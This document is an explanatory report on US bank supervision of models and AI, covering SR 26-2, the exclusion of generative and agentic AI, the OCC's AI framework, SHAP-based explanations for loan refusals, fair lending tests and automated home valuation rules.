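The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models. The threshold gives no relief to BPI's core members, since the group describes its supporters as banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

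Large banks gain more from a sentence near the beginning: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies based this sentence on their rules on the role of supervisory guidance, which BPI says its petition prompted. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

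In the earlier example of a loan-pricing model that only its builders had checked, the examiner could previously have compared the practice with SR 11-7 and issued an MRA. Now the examiner would have to argue that the practice is unsafe or unsound in itself, which is easier if the model has already caused losses than if it only might. The effect of the change depends largely on how readily examiners make that argument, which the public will rarely see.

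Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that the agencies also withdrew. In one, an April 2021 interagency statement, the agencies had explained how the principles of SR 11-7 related to the systems banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law, and stressed that the principles were not binding. Such systems now come under the general guidance. A monitor that uses machine learning to score transactions still meets the new definition of a model, but one that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount probably does not, unless the amount comes from statistical analysis.

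### Four tools compared

BPI's October 2025 proposal and SR 26-2 both exclude some AI, but they divide it in different places.

| Tool | SR 11-7 | BPI's October 2025 proposal | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression credit scorecard | Covered | Covered, if regression does not count as AI | Covered |
| Machine-learning fraud detector | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Generative assistant | Disputed | Excluded | Excluded |
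| AI model for regulatory capital | Covered, with extra rigour | Covered | Covered, unless generative or agentic |

A regression scorecard gives a credit applicant points for factors like income and past repayment, using weights that a statistician has estimated from old loans. It clearly met the 2011 guidance's definition of a model. A bank would now have only a weak case for calling the scorecard simple arithmetic, because the weights come from statistical theory. BPI's proposal would probably have left the scorecard covered, unless the agencies used the broad federal definition of AI that BPI had objected to in 2024. The OCC has also withdrawn its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

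BPI and the agencies disagreed most clearly about the fraud detector. BPI would have excluded it from the guidance because it doesn't calculate capital or liquidity. The agencies kept it in, stating that their principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A bank that scores a million payments a day would have difficulty arguing that the model is immaterial. The bank does get more room to decide how to validate a model that retrains every night, because the agencies accept that the timing of validation depends partly on how often a model changes.

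A generative AI assistant that drafts replies for call-centre staff arguably never met the 2011 definition of a model, because its output is text. The OCC's 2021 handbook called for controls that matched the assistant's risk whether or not it counted as a model, but the OCC withdrew that handbook in April 2026. A footnote in SR 26-2 now leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

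The bank might later ask the same assistant to read company accounts and estimate each borrower's chance of default. Under SR 11-7, that use would have counted as a model because it produces a quantitative estimate. SR 26-2 excludes it because the technology is generative, however much money depends on the estimate. The agencies' exclusion therefore conflicts with BPI's older principle that a tool's use should matter more than its technique.

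A bank might use a machine-learning model to estimate loan losses that feed into its required capital. In 2011, the Federal Reserve called for more extensive and rigorous controls on models that materially affected capital planning. BPI's proposal would have kept such a model under the guidance, and SR 26-2 ranks models that serve regulatory requirements among the riskier ones. If the model were generative, SR 26-2 would exclude it, but BPI's proposal, taken literally, would still cover it. This difference would matter less for banks subject to binding capital rules that already require validation.

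### The dispute over generative and agentic AI

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, as did BPI in its letter to the Financial Stability Board. There was no sign of the request by early December, so BPI had not been able to respond to it.

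RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) argued that regulators had "carved AI out" just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. This overstates the change, because machine-learning models in those businesses remain covered unless they are generative or agentic. The criticism is fairer for AI agents, which the agencies did leave out. An agent that can move money may do more harm than a model that only produces a number for someone to read.

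American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* made the related point that bankers must now resolve many concerns about agentic AI themselves. It cited a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. We can infer little about banks from this figure, and the count started before ChatGPT existed, but courts can hold a firm responsible where its regulator has set no standard.

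Others saw the exclusion as less of a retreat. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggested that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still had to govern it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners had tools they could use without new rules. The footnote on unsafe practices makes clear that banks' duty to operate safely survived the change.

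By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, received suggested questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

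The lack of common federal guidance on generative AI may not suit BPI's members. BPI had complained in part that examiners misunderstood AI and made inconsistent demands. Without common guidance, each examiner could ask a bank different questions, and the bank would have nothing to cite in reply.

The agencies excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed as AI risks grow, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If so, new guidance on generative AI would achieve little unless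 examiners were also free to act on what they find.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework on AI, or "Super Intelligence". It said its model risk principles already cover other AI, so the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic" systems. The OCC also said it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human reviewed and approved it.

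The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, privacy, testing and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The call-centre assistant would therefore face modest scrutiny while it drafts replies, and much more if the bank let it issue refunds.

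Before that change, according to Morrison Foerster, the bank might document what the agent may do, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. It might require staff to approve each refund ("human in the loop") or have them watch the agent with the power to stop it ("human on the loop"). The framework also treats some model risk principles as useful for generative AI, but lets banks adapt how often and how independently they check systems that change quickly or give varying answers. This flexibility resembles the adaptive controls BPI requested in 2025.

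Other parts fit BPI's views less well. The OCC suggests that a complete inventory may help a bank govern AI. In July, BPI and the Institute of International Bankers had called it unrealistic to track every use of AI, because vendors add AI to minor tools without mentioning it. They also wanted senior managers, rather than the board, to set the boundaries for adopting AI, whereas the OCC says both may help decide how much AI risk to accept.

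The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks. The agency doesn't even expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will almost certainly read it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask. SR 11-7 also lacked the force of law, and BPI complained that examiners enforced it regardless. As of early December 2026, BPI does not appear to have responded publicly to the framework.

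## Explainability, fair lending and automated home valuations

Model risk guidance is mainly about protecting the bank, but applicants also have rights when a model helps decide who gets a loan. A lender must tell applicants it rejects why it did so, and it must not discriminate. BPI did not dispute either duty, but it wanted regulators to let banks work out how to meet them.

### Two meanings of explainability

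Explainability is how far people can understand why a model gave a particular output. In its 2021 letter, the Bank Policy Institute used the word for two abilities: a bank's ability to interpret a system and judge how well it works, and its ability to explain a decision to the person affected in terms that person will interpret correctly. For example, a validator checking a loan model might want a chart of how predicted defaults change with income across 50,000 applicants, while a rejected applicant needs two or three reasons that are true of their own application.

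BPI used this distinction to oppose any general rule that AI must be explainable, writing that an "overarching requirement" would "significantly stifle innovation". The law already requires explanations in some areas, such as lending, and BPI warned the agencies not to extend those requirements to models that don't need them. It thought some low-risk models needed no explanation.

The Bank Policy Institute had made much the same case a year earlier to NIST, the federal standards agency, which had drafted four principles for explainable AI. Under the draft, a system should give reasons for each output, users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only in conditions it was designed for. Its *Comments on the Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replied that the depth of an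 explanation should depend on the risk, so banks might hold a consumer lending system to a higher standard than one that checks a customer's identity.

BPI also doubted that anyone could enforce the principles as drafted. There was no common way to measure how accurate an explanation is, and BPI questioned whether 100 percent accuracy was a worthwhile goal, since people often misdescribe their own reasons. It suggested testing whether groups of users understand an explanation, because tailoring one to each individual would be difficult or impossible for many systems.

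The comparison with people is fair up to a point, but a faulty explanation method can mislead thousands of applicants in the same way, while a loan officer's poor explanation misleads one. BPI did consider accuracy, and asked NIST to rewrite a passage that readers might take as permission to give incorrect explanations.

### How SHAP divides up a decision

Some models are simple enough to interpret directly. For others, banks can use "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model's output after the model has produced it. BPI's 2021 letter mentions several, including LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the area around one decision. SHAP divides the difference between one applicant's score and a typical score among the model's inputs, using a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

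A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those who score at least 70. The average score is 74. Dana, a freelance designer, scores 61. She has high credit card balances, irregular deposits into her account and a long history with the bank. Software calculates what the bank's model would predict using only some of Dana's data and typical values for the rest.

| Dana's data used | Score |
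|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Card balances | 68 |
| Irregular deposits | 72 |
| Card balances and irregular deposits | 58 |
| All three, including account history | 61 |

The card balances lower the score by 6 points if the software adds them first, but by 14 if it adds them after the deposits. SHAP takes the average, which is 10. The deposits lower the score by 2 points if added first and by 10 if added after the balances, so their share is 6. The long account history adds 3 points in any order. These shares account for the whole result: 74 − 10 − 6 + 3 = 61.

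Three inputs give only eight combinations to try, but 30 give more than a billion, so the software usually has to use shortcuts.

BPI conceded that these methods offer a "simplified intuition", that each has limitations and that none works for every purpose. It also warned that people can misread an explanation if they don't understand the method behind it. Dana, for example, might conclude from the 6-point share that steadier deposits would raise her score to 67, still too low for approval. Her score would actually rise to 71 and she would get the loan, because high balances lower the score much less when deposits are regular.

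BPI therefore asked the agencies not to require or endorse any particular tool for judging whether a model's design is sound. The request is sensible while the methods are changing, but a bank that uses one of these tools to explain refusals still needs a way to check that its explanations are right.

### From the score to the letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, national origin and age. The Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, cover the main grounds for the decision and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity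 and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

To write Dana's notice, the bank would rank the inputs that lowered her score and put them into plain words. The first reason, that her card balances are too high, is easy to explain. The second is that her income arrives unevenly, although she earns enough over the year. A clerk might choose "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" from the sample reasons in Regulation B, which could lead her to look for better-paid work when she needs steadier payments. The regulation lets the bank write its own reason instead, such as "irregular deposits into your account".

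The bank also has to choose whom to compare Dana with. Suppose it uses people who were only just approved, with an average score of 71. Many of them also have high card balances, so her balance might now account for only 3 points of her shortfall and the deposits for 8, with her account history adding 1. The deposits would then become the main reason for the refusal, without any change to the model or the application. In a model with dozens of inputs, the choice of comparison could affect whether a reason appears in the letter at all.

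### Flexibility and the Bureau's circulars

BPI thought Regulation B was already flexible enough for banks. It praised a July 2020 blog post in which CFPB staff explained that lenders using AI could give reasons that weren't on the sample list. The Bank Policy Institute (2021) asked the agencies to consider restating the post as formal guidance that recognised both "the challenges" and "the promise" of extracting reasons indirectly, as SHAP does.

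The CFPB issued formal guidance, but it was stricter than BPI had wanted. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and could not excuse themselves by saying their models were too complicated to understand.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the clerk's mistake in Dana's case. Lenders could not rely on the sample checklist unless its reasons accurately and specifically described why they had refused the loan. For example, if a model turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, according to BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*. BPI had valued the freedom to add reasons to the list, and the CFPB now told lenders they had to do so when the listed reasons did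 not fit.

BPI had never asked for an exemption from giving reasons. It disagreed with the CFPB over who should bear the risk when an explanation method is wrong. BPI wanted regulators to acknowledge that the methods were imperfect and still developing. The CFPB left the risk with the lender, who could choose a simpler model. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, had gone further in its 2021 reply to the same RFI, asking the agencies to require either explainable models or techniques that could accurately describe a model's reasons.

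The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal covered 67 documents and was "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reported a new "Circular 2026-03" with content very similar to the 2022 circular, but the number may be a mistake for that of the 2022 circular.

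The duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal. Dana's bank would still break the rule if it gave her income as the reason. Consumer lawyers can also still use the withdrawn documents in court, as NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advised. But a lender unsure whether SHAP is good enough now has less official guidance to consult. Even the 2020 blog post may be gone, since the CFPB began removing years of posts from its website in May 2026, according to Ncontracts, a compliance software firm.

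### What BPI asked for on fair lending

BPI made three main requests on discrimination. It wanted examiners to apply the same fair lending standard to AI and older models, and not to "second-guess" a lender's judgement on questions for which regulators had published no guidance. It also wanted regulators to consider safe harbours or pilot programmes for alternative data, information that credit files don't usually contain, such as rent payments, bank account activity or education.

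The first request is reasonable as long as the same standard doesn't mean the same amount of checking. BPI itself wrote that AI may need "substantially more time, attention and effort". A model with hundreds of inputs can combine several that look harmless, such as a postcode and a favourite shop, into a proxy for race.

BPI argued that alternative data, such as records of cash flow and bill payments, could help young people and recent immigrants who have little credit history. It was more wary of social media data, which may reflect a person's class or culture. But cash-flow data can also put some groups at a disadvantage. Dana's irregular deposits counted against her, and if freelance or seasonal work is more common in one ethnic group, the same input will lower that group's approval rate.

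A pilot could show whether this happens. BPI cited the CFPB's 2017 and 2020 letters to Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending, as a good example of a controlled experiment. Such an arrangement gives the regulator evidence it might not otherwise see. But applicants take some of the risk, and BPI did not say what banks should owe them, or have to report, if a trial went badly.

### Measuring a disparity

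Banks test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face affects a protected group unequally. One measure BPI listed is the adverse impact ratio. If a bank approves 75 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 60 ÷ 75, or 0.80. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but BPI's letter gives no threshold for lending and says there is no standard best practice for the tests.

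The choice of measure can change how large a disparity looks. BPI also listed odds ratios. For the same figures, three white applicants are approved for each one refused, compared with 1.5 Black applicants, so the odds ratio is only 0.50. Both measures show the bank where to look for possible discrimination, but neither shows whether it discriminated, because the groups may differ in income, debt or past repayment.

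Banks often don't know their applicants' race because Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting it except for mortgages. They estimate it from surnames and addresses instead. BPI also said that fair lending tests typically cover only one or two protected groups.

Suppose the bank tries removing some inputs that contribute to the gap:

| Model | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
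|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 60% | 0.80 | 30 |
| One input removed | 74% | 65% | 0.88 | 32 |
| Three inputs removed | 72% | 68% | 0.94 | 40 |

Removing one input seems worthwhile. The bank approves 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants, with two more defaults per 1,000 loans and ten fewer approvals per 1,000 white applicants. The next step is harder to judge because it adds 30 approvals for Black applicants but also eight defaults. With the second model, the bank might also turn down more older applicants than it did with the original.

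BPI said fair lending officers regularly face such choices, with no guidance on how much accuracy to give up. A bank is in a difficult position if an examiner sets the standard only after it has chosen a model. But an outside check is most useful for these decisions, because the bank gains from the more accurate model while rejected applicants bear much of the harm. An examiner could require the bank to show which alternatives it tested and why it rejected them, without penalising every choice the examiner would have made differently.

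Consumer groups wanted firmer protection. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Urging Financial Regulators to Consider Fair Lending Risks* (2021), sent with 22 other organisations, called for safeguards against disproportionate adverse impacts from AI.

### Disparate impact in 2026

Federal policy has since moved the other way. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB did so in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The agency now interprets ECOA as banning only intentional discrimination.

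BPI had not asked for this in its 2021 letter, which described testing for disparate impact as a normal part of a bank's work. Even before the rule took effect, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Its examiners are therefore unlikely to question a bank's choice between the models in the table.

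Banks still have reasons to run the tests, because the Fair Housing Act continues to allow disparate impact claims over home loans and some state laws allow them for other kinds of credit, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. If Dana wanted a mortgage, federal law would still allow her to claim that the model's use of irregular deposits had an unjustified effect on her ethnic group, but for an unsecured loan, that claim might depend on her state.

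Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in May, with another advocacy group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders find bias in their models. The companies have a commercial interest in such testing, but they also know the field. BPI's own 2021 letter refers readers to a paper on BLDS's website for descriptions of the tests. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). According to the blog, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB in the end, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

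The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit also challenges the rule's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

### Automated home valuations

A mortgage lender needs to know what a home is worth as well as whether the borrower can repay. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates the value from data such as recent sales nearby, at much lower cost than an appraiser's visit. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a house, and the bank will lend 90 percent of its estimated value. If the AVM's estimate matches the price, the buyer needs $40,000 in cash. If the estimate is $360,000, the bank will lend only $324,000, and the buyer needs $76,000. An AVM that regularly undervalues homes in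 Black neighbourhoods could therefore prevent buyers from purchasing there and reduce how much owners can borrow.

After the financial crisis, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to require quality standards for AVMs. Six agencies, including the banking agencies and the CFPB, proposed a rule in June 2023 and took comments until 21 August. They adopted the final rule in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders and to firms that package mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards:

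- **Confidence in the estimates.** A lender might compare the AVM's values with later sale prices and stop using it in areas where the errors are large.
- **Protection against data manipulation.** A loan officer should not be able to add a bedroom to the records to get a higher value.
- **No conflicts of interest.** Staff who earn a commission on each loan should not be free to run three AVMs and pick the highest figure.
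- **Random testing and review.** Checking only the valuations that customers complain about would miss many that are too high, since a borrower rarely objects to those.
- **Compliance with nondiscrimination law.** The lender needs controls to detect, for example, an AVM that undervalues homes in minority neighbourhoods.

Congress named the first four in the statute, and the agencies added the fifth under authority the statute gave them. No comment from BPI on the 2023 proposal has come to light, so BPI's position on the rule is unclear.

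The rule applies to one kind of software but lets lenders choose their own tests and controls. Unlike SR 26-2, it is binding, and it covers nonbank mortgage lenders as well as banks. The reach of the fifth standard depends on the laws it refers to. The CFPB's change to Regulation B has narrowed one of them, but the Fair Housing Act still covers home valuations that have an unjustified discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.
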